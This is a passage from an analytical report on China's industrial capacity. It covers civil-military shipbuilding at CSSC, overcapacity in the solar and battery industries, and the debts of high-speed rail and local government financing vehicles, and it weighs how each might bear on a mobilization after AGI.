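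Direct support is now too small to explain China's lead by itself. The OECD found that Chinese yards charged nearly 10% less than competitors for mid-sized container ships and about 14% less for the largest tankers carrying refined fuels. Factory wages in China are less than a third of South Korea's. Chinese yards also buy cheap steel from a heavily subsidized industry.

### Merchant ships and warships at CSSC

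The China State Shipbuilding Corporation (CSSC) is the world's largest builder of merchant ships and the main builder of China's warships. It employs more than 200,000 people and earned only 23% of its 2023 revenue from defense, compared with an average of 56% at large arms companies, according to the CSIS study *Ship Wars* (Funaiole, Hart and Powers-Riggs, 2025).

The study sorted the 307 Chinese yards that were active between 2019 and 2024 by their links to the military:

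| Type of yard | Yards | Merchant output, 2019–2024 (million gross tons) | Share going to foreign buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSSC yards known to build warships | 12 | 28.1 | 75% |
| Other CSSC yards | 23 | 37.5 | 76% |
| Yards of other state firms | 46 | 39.3 | 58% |
| Private or foreign-owned yards | 226 | 59.3 | 71% |

At the 12 warship yards, crews can build a destroyer and a container ship on the same site, sharing dry docks and steel. CSSC has moved several of its largest yards to huge new bases on Changxing Island in Shanghai and Longxue Island in Guangzhou, where satellite images show naval and merchant ships side by side. The Maritime Executive's *China Continued Shipbuilding Dominance in 2025 Raking in Most Orders* (2026) reports that the same trained workforce builds both.

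CSSC can also move whole yards between its commercial and military businesses. In 2016 one of its predecessors put a large commercial yard in Qingdao under Wuchang, a submarine builder.

Naval and merchant work support each other in bad years. After 2008, naval contracts kept some yards busy when merchant orders vanished. Funaiole and colleagues cite an estimate that an aircraft carrier gives a yard as much work as ten bulk carriers or supertankers. Merchant orders in turn help pay for docks, cranes and permanent staff that the navy also uses. It is unclear how much they contribute, and Funaiole says individual payments cannot be traced through the company.

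A yard that switches between commercial ships and warships may build both less efficiently, because warships have denser wiring and piping, need tighter security and follow a different construction sequence. Funaiole thinks Beijing has accepted this loss of efficiency for the strategic benefits.

### How fast the navy has grown

Two of CSSC's mixed yards, Jiangnan and Dalian, build the Type 055, China's largest destroyer. Jiangnan began building the first, the *Nanchang*, in 2014 and launched it in June 2017. The navy commissioned it 30 months later, in January 2020, so about half of the total time came after launch. In that stage, workers install and test much of a warship's equipment and the crew learns to operate it. The navy commissioned another Type 055, the *Dalian*, in April 2021, 34 months after its launch in July 2018.

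An American destroyer can go from launch to commissioning just as quickly. The *Jack H. Lucas*, the first of a new version of the US Navy's standard destroyer, was launched in 2021 and commissioned 28 months later, in 2023. China's advantage was that it built more ships at once. The Dalian yard launched two Type 055s on the same day, and by early 2023 China's navy had eight in service. China's railway construction also gained more from working on many sections at once than from finishing each section unusually fast.

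China's navy already has more warships than the US Navy. The Pentagon counted about 370 in 2023, and Funaiole expects about 425 by 2030. At that rate, the number of ships would double in roughly 35 years. The ship count understates the growth in the navy's strength, because it has been replacing small, old vessels with destroyers and aircraft carriers. Even so, the fleet has grown much more slowly than merchant shipbuilding output did in the 2000s.

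### The 232-fold estimate

A US Office of Naval Intelligence briefing slide that became public in 2023 estimated China's shipbuilding capacity at about 23.2 million tons a year and America's at less than 100,000. The widely quoted claim that China has 232 times the capacity of the United States comes from dividing these two figures.

The Chinese figure is close to actual merchant output. The yards in the CSIS study delivered about 27 million gross tons a year between 2019 and 2024. The ratio therefore mainly compares the two countries' output of tankers, bulk carriers and container ships, and the United States builds almost none of these. Its large yards work mainly for the navy, and their destroyers and submarines hardly count in the ratio.

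The ratio is also unstable because the American figure is so small. One extra 100,000-ton ship a year from an American yard would roughly halve the ratio. In 2024 the United States accounted for 0.11% of world output and China for about half, which would put the ratio at more than 450 to 1. In 2025 US merchant output was effectively zero, so the ratio would be infinite, although American yards were still building warships.

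The estimate reflects a real advantage, since China has far more of the large docks, heavy cranes and experienced welders it would need to repair damaged ships or replace lost ones. But it doesn't measure how many radars, missiles or trained crews either country could supply, so it isn't a sound basis for predicting how many warships China could build.

### Turning merchant yards to war

The 12 warship yards have been delivering about 4.7 million gross tons of merchant ships a year, equal to roughly 29 supertankers. If China ordered them to stop all merchant work, and if ten supertankers take as much work as one aircraft carrier, the yards would have enough spare labor for about three more carriers a year. China has commissioned three carriers in total, one of which it refitted from an unfinished Soviet hull.

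Few people think China could really turn its merchant shipbuilding capacity into extra aircraft carriers. China can build hulls in abundance, but each extra carrier would also need aircraft, pilots, launch equipment, radars and escorts, and the merchant yards supply none of these.

Engines are another constraint. According to arms-transfer records that Funaiole cites, Chinese factories built 144 French-designed diesels under license for 72 small frigates between 2010 and 2025. They probably built another 66 German-designed ones for 33 destroyers. Each ship needed two, so building twice as many ships would have required twice as many engines. The engines that drive large merchant ships are mostly too big and slow for a destroyer. Because the factories are in China, a foreign embargo would not stop them immediately, but they might still need imported parts.

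Naval crews take years to train. A Type 055 destroyer needs about 300 sailors, while a large merchant ship can sail with 20 to 25. Wuhan could staff its emergency hospitals with doctors from other provinces, but China has no similar reserve of experienced naval officers outside its existing fleet.

Full order books also make a quick switch to warships expensive. BIMCO calculates that Chinese yards have enough orders for 4.2 years at their best recent pace, compared with 1.9 years in South Korea. Most leading Chinese yards have no free slots before 2029, according to Kuehne+Nagel's *Containership orderbook set to breach 40%*. Every extra warship at one of these yards would delay merchant ships already ordered, mostly by foreign customers. China would lose export income and might have to pay compensation.

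In a war, foreign buyers might cancel orders or be unable to collect their ships, which would free docks and workers. But China would need merchant ships to replace its losses and keep supplies moving, so the navy could not take over every dock.

Shipyards could probably help the military fastest by repairing warships and converting existing vessels. Since 2015, official technical standards have required new civilian ships for China's merchant fleet to meet certain military specifications. Vehicle ferries and car carriers can transport troops and trucks with few changes, and tankers can carry fuel for the navy. Converting ships would add capacity quickly, as converting exhibition halls did in Wuhan, but with similar limits, since a car carrier can bring tanks to a port but cannot defend itself or do the job of a destroyer.

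Shared yards could still speed up a longer naval expansion. A country with only a few naval yards would first have to build docks and train thousands of shipfitters, which could take years. China could start new hulls in docks it already has and move welders and supervisors from merchant work. Meanwhile, it could expand the factories that make engines, radars and missiles, which would still be bottlenecks.

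Barwick and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They identified 13 state-owned yards that build both naval and merchant ships. Deliveries of each type from these yards grew several-fold between 2006 and 2013. Naval production seems to have accelerated after the financial crisis, just as merchant orders were disappearing. They call this evidence only suggestive because their naval data are sparse. China was also spending more on its navy in those years and might have expanded the fleet without any merchant yards. Still, the timing fits the idea that warships are easiest to add when merchant work is scarce.

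By that logic, 2026 is a difficult time to divert a yard to naval work, and the early 2030s could be easier. CSSC's Hudong-Zhonghua yard in Shanghai, which also builds warships, had more than 150 billion yuan of orders at the end of 2025. It plans to double its capacity by 2030, according to the Shanghai government's *Hudong-Zhonghua sees high-end shipbuilding as growth anchor* (2026). BIMCO warns that yards expanding to meet today's orders could have idle docks if demand weakens. The navy could then use those docks without displacing commercial orders, provided China had also expanded its supply of engines, weapons and sailors.

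## Overcapacity as waste and as reserve

Idle docks could help China's navy only because investors once built too many of them. Solar firms have since overbuilt on a much larger scale. In 2025 Chinese factories had the capacity to make 1,089 GW of solar modules but made 575 GW, a utilization rate of 53%.

A forecaster who used the industry's module capacity to estimate its output would get nearly twice the actual figure. Capacity doubled every 2.3 years between 2020 and 2025, so the error equals about two years of capacity growth.

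### Utilization in solar and batteries

| Product | Capacity, end of 2020 | Capacity, end of 2025 | Output, 2025 | Utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polysilicon (million metric tons) | 0.46 | 3.5 | about 1.3 | 38% |
| Wafers (GW) | 240 | 1,500 | about 680 | 45% |
| Cells (GW) | 201 | 1,400 | about 670 | 48% |
| Modules (GW) | 244 | 1,089 | 575 | 53% |

The 2025 module figures are from OPIS's *China’s Solar Growth to Slow Amid Rising Overseas Demand*, and the other capacities are from TaiyangNews' *CPIA*. The 2025 output figures for polysilicon, wafers and cells are full-year estimates, scaled up from the ten-month totals in TaiyangNews' *China’s Solar PV Manufacturing Faces Demand, Pricing Reset In 2025*. Scaling up module output in the same way would overstate it by 7%, so these three estimates may also be a little high.

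Smaller firms had most of the idle module lines. The ten largest makers had 52% of the capacity but made 64% of the modules, which puts their utilization at 66%. The others averaged 39%. Factories outside China ran at 35%.

Some of China's polysilicon capacity is hardly usable. The commentator Shu Shu cites industry figures of 3.4 to 3.6 million tons for nominal capacity in mid-2026, but only 2.3 to 2.5 million for effective capacity. The difference includes plants that use too much energy to compete. Measured against that effective capacity, utilization in 2025 would have been 53% to 58%.

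The battery industry is much busier, though its figures are less complete. Chinese firms made 1,833 GWh of vehicle and storage batteries in the first nine months of 2026, 63% more than a year earlier, according to 中新经纬's *前9月我国动力和储能电池累计产量同比增长63.4%* (2026). They sold 595 GWh of storage cells, an annual rate of about 794 GWh. Tian Qingjun, a senior vice president at the energy company Envision, expected the industry to have 1,200 to 1,500 GWh of storage-cell capacity by the end of 2026. Sales at that annual rate imply utilization of 53% to 66%.

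The true rate for storage cells was probably higher, because the year-end capacity includes lines that opened too late to contribute much. CATL told investors that its lines were saturated in the first half of the year and that new capacity had since eased the pressure. Tian also counted more than 2,000 GWh of planned capacity. Dividing sales by that figure would give a rate of 40%, but many of those factories do not exist yet.

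### How rival cities and firms built too much

CSIS's *China’s Solar Industry Is in Upheaval* traces much of the solar glut to China's 2020 pledge to cut carbon emissions. Local governments responded with generous incentives for solar firms, which attracted a lot of repetitive investment. A city that wins a factory keeps the jobs and much of the tax revenue. The extra output lowers prices for every producer in the country, but most of them are elsewhere, so the city has little reason to limit its incentives.

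Firms had a similar incentive. During the polysilicon shortage of 2021, any one producer could expect to profit from a new plant, but many decided to build at once. As the new plants opened during 2023, the price of polysilicon fell from 230,000 yuan a ton to 65,000.

Plants do not close quickly when prices are low. Suppose a polysilicon plant's full cost is 40 yuan per kilogram, including 12 yuan of debt service and depreciation that the owner bears whether or not the plant runs. If the price falls to 32 yuan, the owner loses eight yuan on each kilogram the plant makes, but would lose 12 yuan on each kilogram it would have made if it stopped. The plant therefore keeps running, and its output helps keep the price low. Stopping makes sense only when the price falls below the remaining 28 yuan, the cash cost.

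Actual prices have behaved much like this. In late 2026, the wafer maker TCL Zhonghuan reported that prices were staying within a narrow range around cash costs (陆, 2026, *光伏六巨头前三季度亏损250亿元*). Stopping a polysilicon plant can also be expensive in itself, and Tian warns that battery lines are costly to shut down and restart.

An owner who stops production may still keep the plant in the hope that a competitor will give up first, and lenders can make this possible. By September 2026, LONGi had lost money for 12 quarters in a row, and over that time its liabilities had risen from 57% to 67% of its assets (魏, 2026, *资金博弈光伏周期底部，三季度主产业链亏损逾300亿*). Of 22 main solar manufacturers, five had liabilities above 80% of their assets, and one owed more than its assets were worth.

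A bank that forces such a firm to close has to recognize its losses on the loans, and the local government loses an employer it spent years supporting. Extending the loans can postpone both losses. Some analysts expect more closures in the first half of 2027, as loans from the last expansion come due, but that will depend on how many of those loans the banks renew.

### Prices, losses and job cuts

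Between 2021 and 2025, prices fell by 76% for polysilicon, 83% for wafers, 71% for cells and 62% for modules, according to Caixin Global's *China’s New Solar Power Capacity to Drop for First Time in Seven* (2026). Part of the fall came from firms finding cheaper ways to make better panels, but prices fell further than costs did. The industry lost 31 billion yuan in the first ten months of 2025, and 魏 found that the 22 main manufacturers lost 31.4 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026.

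More than 90% of major Chinese solar manufacturers were reporting net losses by late 2026, according to the IEA report summarized in *Over 90% of China's solar supply chain is reporting losses, says IEA* (2026).

CSIS reports that the five largest solar firms cut their workforce by more than 30% in 2024. The cuts continued in 2026 and spread from factories to research departments. Jiemian News compared the accounts of seven firms and found that all of them paid their employees less in the first half of 2026 than in the first half of 2025. One paid 31% less.

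Battery makers did much better than solar manufacturers, although they also compete fiercely. CATL earned 64.5 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026. *财报横评丨7家动力电池企业三季报比拼* (刘, 2026) compares seven battery firms, only one of which made a loss. Local governments supported both industries, but their results differed in 2026 because battery sales rose by more than half while China's solar installations fell by more than half.

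### What the anti-involution campaign had achieved by late 2026

By November 2026, the government's "anti-involution" campaign against price wars and excess capacity had reduced output and raised some prices, but it had closed few plants.

In mid-2025 the polysilicon industry planned a fund to buy and retire about a third of its inefficient capacity. The resulting company started in December with 3 billion yuan of capital, according to CSIS. That is about a tenth of what the 22 solar manufacturers lost over the next nine months. Nominal polysilicon capacity was about 3.5 million tons in August 2026, the same as at the end of 2025.

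Producers then tried to control prices directly. In August 2026, eight firms with more than 90% of effective polysilicon capacity pledged not to sell below a standard measure of cost, even in tenders (Zhang 2026, *Eight major polysilicon producers in China pledge to avoid below-cost sales*). Shu Shu points out that the pledge carried no company seals and was not legally binding, but that it could still break China's antitrust law, which also covers informal coordination between competitors.

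The eight met again in Hangzhou on October 11. They set a floor of 43,000 yuan a ton including tax and agreed to cut output, according to broker research summarized by the financial site CFi. Polysilicon had been selling for 30,000 to 32,000 yuan a ton in late July, according to Caixin Global's *China Moves to Rein In Solar Price War as Oversupply Batters Industry* (2026). By mid-October the price had recovered to about 40,000, still below the floor.

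Stocks kept growing, from just over 500,000 tons in the summer to 587,000 at the end of October. Forecasts for November put output at 84,000 tons and demand at 90,000. If producers reduced their stocks by 6,000 tons a month, clearing the surplus would take eight years.

Beijing also stopped refunding tax on solar exports in April 2026, according to *China's Solar Boom Hits A Wall As Industry Losses Mount* (Slav, 2026). The refunds had let manufacturers charge foreign customers less, so public money was helping to fund the price war. Ending them saves that money but makes exports more expensive and could leave more factories idle. Solar equipment exports in July were 21% lower than a year earlier, though American tariffs and weak demand also contributed.

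Mandatory standards could do more to close plants. From January 1, 2027, three national standards will limit the energy that polysilicon and wafer factories use and set minimum efficiencies for modules and inverters. Research by the investment bank CICC, cited in Securities Daily, found that most second- and third-tier solar firms have neither the money nor the technical scope to upgrade their lines. If regulators enforce the standards, some of these firms will have to stop production.

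Liu Hanyuan, the chairman of Tongwei, said on November 18 that the campaign had not yet achieved much and put the solar industry's utilization at about 50%. He thinks polysilicon has the best chance of success because five or six firms control more than 80% of capacity. Tongwei would benefit from higher prices, so his optimism about polysilicon is less convincing than his admission that the campaign has achieved little so far.

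### Could China use its idle solar factories?

One reading of these figures is that China wasted a great deal of money. It built roughly twice as many module factories as it needed, and much of the new capacity that impresses foreign observers never produced anything. Another reading is that the idle factories are a reserve that could raise output within months, because the slow work of finding land, connecting power and installing machines is already done.

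China has used spare capacity as a reserve before, in its solar factories in 2013 and more recently in its reopened shipyards. Polysilicon plants can also change their output fairly quickly. Tongwei, for example, raised its operating rate starting in June 2026, when the rainy season made hydropower plentiful in southwestern China.

The size of the solar reserve depends on how many idle lines still work. If every module factory ran at 85% of capacity, China would make about 350 GW more a year than it did in 2025. If only the ten largest firms could reach that rate, the gain would be about 110 GW. There is enough polysilicon for either increase. In 2025 the industry used roughly 2,000 tons for each gigawatt of wafers, so the stocks at the end of October 2026 would supply almost 300 GW of panels.

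Solar factories with old equipment could still make useful panels in an emergency, though few buyers want those panels while better ones are this cheap. TOPCon, a newer type of solar cell, went from 8% to 70% of the market in three years, and lines for the older PERC type lost most of their customers. CSIS gives an average efficiency of 21.8% for PERC cells in 2018 and 25.4% for TOPCon cells in 2024, so a panel made with the older cells produces about 14% less power from the same area. Officials could suspend the 2027 standards if they needed the output.

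Machines that firms have sold or stripped for parts are a more serious loss, and capacity statistics do not show how many there are. Workers have left too. Eco-Business' *Behind the layoffs in China’s solar industry* reports that companies are automating production and moving staff from factory floors to sales and more advanced products. A restarted factory would need fewer people because of automation, but it would still need technicians who know its equipment, and they become harder to find the longer it stands idle.

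### Power for data centers

If China used the extra panels to power new data centers, and they produced an average of 14% of their rated output over the year, 110 to 350 GW of panels would supply 15 to 49 GW on average. Each year of production at the higher rate would add enough power for dozens of very large data centers.

Data centers also run at night. Sixteen hours of storage for 15 GW takes 240 GWh of batteries, or nearly four months of China's storage-cell sales at the 2026 pace. For 49 GW it takes 784 GWh, about a full year's sales. Several cloudy days in a row would require more batteries or another source of power. The builders would also need transformers, grid connections and computer chips, which solar factories can't supply.

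Unlike modules, good storage cells were scarce in 2026. Orders for the most common large cell, rated at 314 amp-hours, already ran into the second quarter of 2027, according to *规划产能接近2000GWh，头部电芯依然“一芯难求” 储能行业为何没形成充裕供给？* (胥, 2026). Deng Song, the chief marketing officer of a battery company in the GCL group, told 胥 that many smaller factories could not supply this market because they lacked the technology or had not passed customers' tests. Firms had also halted some projects because the cells they were meant to make had become outdated.

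Deng expected some car-battery lines to switch to storage cells in late 2026. But storage customers want cells that last for many more charging cycles, and they won't buy from a converted line until it meets their safety and quality requirements. Raw materials were another limit. Lithium carbonate cost 132% more on average in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, and Deng warned of shortages throughout the supply chain in 2027.

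The battery boom is the best recent test of the reserve argument, and the result is mixed. Firms sold 112% more storage cells in the first nine months of 2026 than a year earlier, but spare capacity at weak firms did not prevent a shortage at good ones. CATL's lines were already full, so it needed new capacity. Buyers also paid more, as the average winning bid for a four-hour storage system rose 21% in the first half of the year.

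A government that needed batteries quickly could redirect exports to domestic use instead of relying on idle factories. China exported 103 GWh of storage cells and 200 GWh of vehicle batteries in the first nine months of 2026. Keeping some of these at home would increase domestic supply, but foreign customers would get fewer.

### Batteries for drones and robots

Drones and robots need far less battery capacity than data centers do. The table uses assumed capacities of 2 kilowatt-hours for a humanoid robot and 0.1 for a small drone, and compares the totals with the 237.8 GWh of batteries that Chinese factories made in September 2026.

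| Product | Batteries needed | Equivalent production time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million humanoid robots | 2 GWh | 6 hours |
| 100 million small drones | 10 GWh | 30 hours |

China could therefore supply enough battery capacity for a very large number of robots without restarting any idle lines, but the cells would have to suit the robots. A 314 amp-hour storage cell weighs more than five kilograms, so it is useless in a small drone, which needs light cells that discharge quickly. Factories that already make batteries for power tools and consumer electronics would be a better place to start than an unfinished storage-cell plant.

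The other parts of a robot would be harder to get. Idle solar and battery lines cannot make its motors, gearboxes, sensors or chips. A robot maker that took over a solar factory would gain a building, a power connection and some workers with factory experience, but would still have to order new equipment because the machines on a module line have little use in a robot factory. Denain and Rivière found that refitting an old factory in China saves little time over building a new one, so a robot maker would probably gain much less from an idle solar factory than a solar firm would.

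### Would China have grown as fast without the excess?

Fast growth produces some overcapacity even if nobody duplicates anyone else's plans. Suppose demand has been doubling every T years, a factory takes L years to build, and firms start enough factories to meet the demand they expect when these open. If demand then stops growing, utilization falls to:

U = 2^(−L/T)

The table applies this to module factories, with L at six months, and to polysilicon plants, with L at 18 months.

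| Doubling time of demand before it levels off | Module factories | Polysilicon plants |
|---|---|---|
| Two years | 84% | 59% |
| One year | 71% | 35% |
| Actual utilization in 2025 | 53% | 38% |

China's solar installations doubled about once a year between 2021 and 2023. If polysilicon producers expected that to continue, construction delays of 18 months could alone explain most of their idle capacity. But Caixin Global reports that polysilicon capacity grew by another 9% in 2025, two years after the price collapsed, which such delays cannot easily explain. They also cannot explain why module factories, which firms can build quickly, were almost half idle. In both cases, cities and lenders probably kept supporting plants that the market did not need.

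By 2025 China could have done without many of these plants. If the ten largest module makers had run at 90% of capacity, they could have made 88% of the country's output. In shipbuilding, Barwick and colleagues similarly found that subsidies for new yards mostly attracted small, inefficient firms.

But the best firms are much easier to identify afterward. Nobody knew in 2020 who would lead the solar industry five years later, and the government's list of favored shipyards shows how badly officials can choose. Competition also pushed solar firms to replace their technology within a few years and to cut prices so far that many more people bought panels. A planner who had backed only ten firms from the start would have wasted less money but might have made slower progress. China probably had to accept some excess in return for its speed, though much less than it had by 2025.

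The government is now trying to prevent the same excess in batteries. An employee of a storage company told Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet, in September 2026 that firms could no longer add storage-cell capacity without official approval. This could spare the industry a collapse like the one in solar. But officials are restricting new factories while the best producers are sold out, so if demand keeps rising, the limits may slow growth as well as reduce waste.

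## Debt and other deferred costs

Debt is a cost of building fast that is easier to overlook than idle solar factories, and the railway has by far the most debt of the five builds. In June 2026 the national railway company, China State Railway Group, owed about 6.25 trillion yuan ($930 billion). Borrowing let China open lines years before passengers could have paid for them. But if the country is still paying for its last building program, it may have less money for a mobilization after AGI.

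### Who pays for a railway

Before 2004 the railway ministry usually financed new lines itself. Since then, joint ventures with provinces have built most large lines. They borrow about half their money, mainly from Chinese banks. Local governments contribute land, resettle the people living along the route, and waive some local taxes.

Once a line opens, the regional branch of the national railway usually runs the trains and keeps the fares. It pays the joint venture a charge for each train, and the joint venture uses this money to maintain the track and repay the banks. In a few cases, including the Beijing–Shanghai line, the joint venture collects the fares and pays the railway to run the trains.

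Lawrence and colleagues give average revenues and costs for 2016. The table applies these averages to two typical lines, with amounts in millions of yuan per kilometer per year. It combines the accounts of the railway and the joint venture as if they were one business, and assumes that banks lent half the construction cost for 20 years at 5% interest.

| | 350 km/h line with 30 million passengers a year | 250 km/h line with 15 million passengers a year |
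|---|---|---|
| Fares | 15.00 | 4.20 |
| Running the trains | 6.90 | 2.85 |
| Maintaining the track | 2.30 | 1.80 |
| Interest in the first year | 3.25 | 2.75 |
| Loan repayment | 3.25 | 2.75 |
| Shortfall | 0.70 | 5.95 |

Passenger numbers here mean the average number of people who travel over each kilometer in a year, in both directions. The number a line needs to break even is:

D = (M + I + R) / (f − c)

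To break even, a line's fares must cover the cost of running the trains plus maintenance, interest and loan repayment. On the faster line, the last three total 8.8 million yuan per kilometer each year. Each passenger-kilometer brings in 0.50 yuan and costs 0.23 yuan to run, leaving 0.27 yuan, so the line needs about 33 million passengers a year. On the slower line the margin is only 0.09 yuan, and the line needs more than 80 million. Japan's Tokyo–Osaka line carries about 95 million, but no European high-speed line carries more than 20 million.

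Real lines show the same divide. Lawrence and colleagues compared 31 Chinese lines using 2016 traffic. All 15 of the faster lines earned enough to maintain their track. Nine of them could also pay interest, and five of those nine, all in the east, could repay their loans as well. Of the 16 slower lines, only five could pay for maintenance and none could pay interest.

Western lines often lose money because they connect smaller cities over longer distances. Many were also designed for lower speeds, and the government had barely changed fares on slower lines since 2007. Lawrence and colleagues put the long-run financial return at 9.7% for the faster lines and 0.2% for the slower ones. They attribute 5.7 percentage points of that gap to lower revenue per passenger and 3.8 to lighter traffic. The losses therefore result partly from a choice to keep fares low. The railway gained the power to set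 fares on the slower lines in 2016, and the first line to use it, on the southeast coast, raised them by more than 23% on average.

A feeder line that loses money can still bring passengers to a profitable main line, and up to 30% of the traffic on main lines starts or ends on a feeder line. But someone still has to cover the feeder line's shortfall. Often the regional railway has maintained the track without being paid, or the national company has taken over some of the loan payments.

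### The national railway's debt

China State Railway Group earned a net profit of 13.0 billion yuan on revenue of 914.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to 新华网's *前三季度国铁集团实现营业总收入9143亿元* (2026). That is a margin of 1.4%. Most of the profit came in the summer. The company made only 1.85 billion yuan in the first half, which was still a record, according to Yicai Global's *China State Railway Grows First-Half Earnings on Robust Demand, Lower Debt Ratio* (2026).

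The Beijing–Shanghai line is far more profitable. Its owner earned a profit of 10.7 billion yuan on revenue of 33.6 billion over the same nine months, according to 每日经济新闻's *京沪高铁：前三季度净利润同比增长4.02%* (2026). That profit equaled 82% of the national group's, though the line makes up less than 3% of the high-speed network.

About 5.1 trillion yuan of the group's liabilities are loans and bonds. Financing costs, mostly interest, came to 32.7 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2026, or 11% of revenue. That was 9% less than a year earlier, largely because the railway now borrows at lower rates. It paid 6% on a 20-year bond in October 2011 and 2.28% on a 30-year bond in August 2026. If its average interest rate rose by one percentage point, it would pay another 51 billion yuan a year in interest, nearly four times its profit for the first nine months of 2026.

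The railway can pay its interest but still borrows to build. In the first quarter, its operations brought in 51 billion yuan in cash. It paid 25 billion in interest and dividends and spent 130 billion on construction and equipment. New loans and money from its partners covered much of the difference.

Debt has not stopped construction. Railway investment reached 901.5 billion yuan in 2025 (Xinhua, *China's railway fixed-asset investment up 2.6 pct in first five months*, 2026). Investment growth slowed to 1.5% in the first eight months of 2026 (Xinhua, *China's railway fixed-asset investment up 1.5 pct in first 8 months*, 2026). The railway's liabilities fell slightly as a share of its assets, from 62.0% at the end of 2025 to 61.5% in September.

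### What the 8% return counts

A railway can lose money and still be worth building if it saves people enough time. Lawrence and colleagues estimated that the high-speed lines open at the end of 2015 would return 8% a year to Chinese society. The table gives their estimates of costs and benefits in billions of 2015 yuan, discounted at 7% a year.

| Item | Value |
|---|---|
| Passengers' time saved | 2,209 |
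| Lower operating costs across all forms of transport | 889 |
| Regional development | 596 |
| New trips | 473 |
| Construction avoided on older railways | 442 |
| Fewer road accidents and less congestion | 11 |
| Greenhouse gases | −126 |
| Track maintenance | −465 |
| Construction | −3,367 |
| Net benefit | 662 |

Fares do not appear in the table because they only move money from passengers to the railway. The time savings matter most, and if they were half as large, the return would fall to 5.8%. The figure for regional development is the least certain because Lawrence and colleagues set it at 20% of the other benefits, based on studies from other countries rather than measurements in China. Without this benefit, the return would be about 7%.

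Lines opened since 2015 will probably have lower returns on average than earlier ones, because China built many of its busiest corridors first and later lines generally serve fewer people. The 2015 network carried 23 million passengers a year over each kilometer. Its return would fall to about 5% if it carried 15 million, and to zero if it carried seven million.

Some lines are exceptions, because a new line can save a lot of time where the old journey was very slow. The World Bank evaluated four finished lines that it had helped finance and estimated returns of 8% to 18%, with the highest for the line from Guiyang, in the mountainous southwest, to Guangzhou. But the bank chose which projects to support, so these four are not a fair sample of the later network.

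Even good lines take a long time to pay off. Counting only the railway's own costs and revenue, Lawrence and colleagues estimated the return on the 2015 network at −2.4% for the period to 2025 and 4.1% for the period to 2035. A government that needed results within five years could not expect similar projects to pay for themselves by then.

China also has to maintain what it built, which for 50,000 km of high-speed track costs roughly 90 to 115 billion yuan a year at the 2016 rates. Construction released 25,000 to 35,000 tons of carbon dioxide per kilometer, mostly from making cement and steel. Cleaner travel does not make up for those emissions over the 30 years that Lawrence and colleagues studied.

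### Land sales and local-government financing vehicles

High-speed rail stations helped cities sell land. At least 139 cities planned a "new town" around a station, according to research that Lawrence and colleagues cite, and a station raised nearby land values by about 3% to 13%. Some new towns, such as the one in Bengbu, became lively districts. Many others failed because they were cut off from the existing city or had too many apartments.

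Cities paid for roads, sewers and industrial parks in a similar way, often through local-government financing vehicles. These are companies that local governments own and use to borrow for public works outside the official budget. Local governments set them up by giving them money, land or shares (Chen 2026, *China's Pace of Shutting Down Local Gov’t Financing Vehicles Speeds Up*). A typical vehicle borrowed from banks and investors to build roads and utilities, which raised the value of the surrounding land. The city then sold plots to housing developers and used the proceeds to pay the vehicle.

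Income from housing land also let cities prepare industrial parks and sell plots in them cheaply to manufacturers. Land finance therefore supported the competition between cities that helped the solar and battery industries grow so fast.

The property slump took away much of that income. Housing investment fell from 12.3% of GDP in 2020 to 6.1% in 2025, according to UDLAP's *The Real Estate Crisis*, which summarizes an IMF report. *城投“退平台”倒计时七个月* (徐, 2026) describes land sales as the vehicles' most important source of cash. In the first ten months of 2026, these sales brought in 1.85 trillion yuan, 25.8% less than a year earlier.

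How much debt China has depends on how many of the vehicles' loans one counts:

| Measure | Year | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Official government debt | 2025 | 73.2% |
| IMF's standard measure, which includes some vehicle debt | 2026 | 107% |
| IMF's "augmented" measure, which includes all vehicle debt | 2025 | 126.6% |
| | 2026 | 135.3% |
| | 2030 (forecast) | 153.7% |

The official figure is from 盧 (2026), *中國稱去年政府負債率73.2％ IMF質疑太低*, and the augmented figures are from the IMF (2026). Continuum Economics' *China: Debt Surge Problems* gives the standard measure and explains how it differs from the augmented one.

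The official and augmented figures for China's government debt in 2025 are about 75 trillion yuan apart. Local government financing vehicles could account for most of the gap, since they had about 70 trillion yuan of interest-bearing debt at the end of 2025 (胡, 2026, *十年化债复盘*).

The railway's liabilities of 6.25 trillion yuan are less than a tenth of what local government financing vehicles owe, though the two totals overlap slightly where provinces borrowed to buy their stakes in railways. High-speed rail therefore did not cause most of China's debt problem. Neither did shipbuilding, whose estimated subsidies over eight years came to a tenth of the railway's liabilities. The vehicles' borrowing for solar and battery factories is harder to estimate, because the same vehicle might build a city's streets, housing and industrial park.

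### The debt swap

In November 2024 Beijing announced a plan to deal with 14.3 trillion yuan of "hidden" debt, which local governments are expected to repay but keep off their official books. According to 中国经营报's *化债“下半场”* (2026), local governments could replace hidden debt by issuing 6 trillion yuan of new bonds between 2024 and 2026 and using another 4 trillion from their regular bond quotas by 2028. A further 2 trillion yuan of the debt, borrowed to rebuild run-down housing, would be repaid on its original schedule. That left 2.3 trillion yuan for local governments to pay off themselves by the end of 2028.

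By the end of September 2026, local governments had issued 98.3% of the first part's 6 trillion yuan, according to 东方财富网's *财政部：6万亿置换隐性债务限额发行进度达到98.3%* (2026). They had used 7.47 trillion yuan by June, according to an analysis by the investment bank Nomura reported in 米宅's *10万亿化债接近尾声，钱都去哪儿了？* (2026). About half of that replaced bank loans, and 13% repaid the vehicles' bonds. Most of the rest repaid more expensive kinds of borrowing and overdue bills from companies.

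The swap has lowered the cost of the debt and postponed repayment but has not reduced the total. Chen reports that the number of financing vehicles fell by 92% between March 2023 and September 2026, and the rest are due to go by the end of June 2027. But a vehicle can leave the official list without paying off its commercial debt if creditors holding two-thirds of that debt agree. Many former vehicles still depend on government subsidies.

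An analyst at the rating agency S&P told 徐 that growth in the debt of local government financing vehicles had slowed from more than 10% a year to about 4%. By late November 2026 the vehicles had repaid 515 billion yuan more in bonds than they had issued that year, but they were relying more on banks, which now supply over half of their debt. Cheng (2026) warns in *China's LGFVs Face Test of Survival After Debt Cleanup* that policy support is receding and refinancing is becoming harder.

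In an earlier swap, between 2015 and 2018, local governments converted 12.2 trillion yuan of older debt into official bonds. Hidden debt built up again, even though the rules already barred financing vehicles from borrowing on a government's behalf. Beijing can evidently relieve local governments when it has to, but it has found it much harder to stop them borrowing.

### Would debt limit a mobilization?

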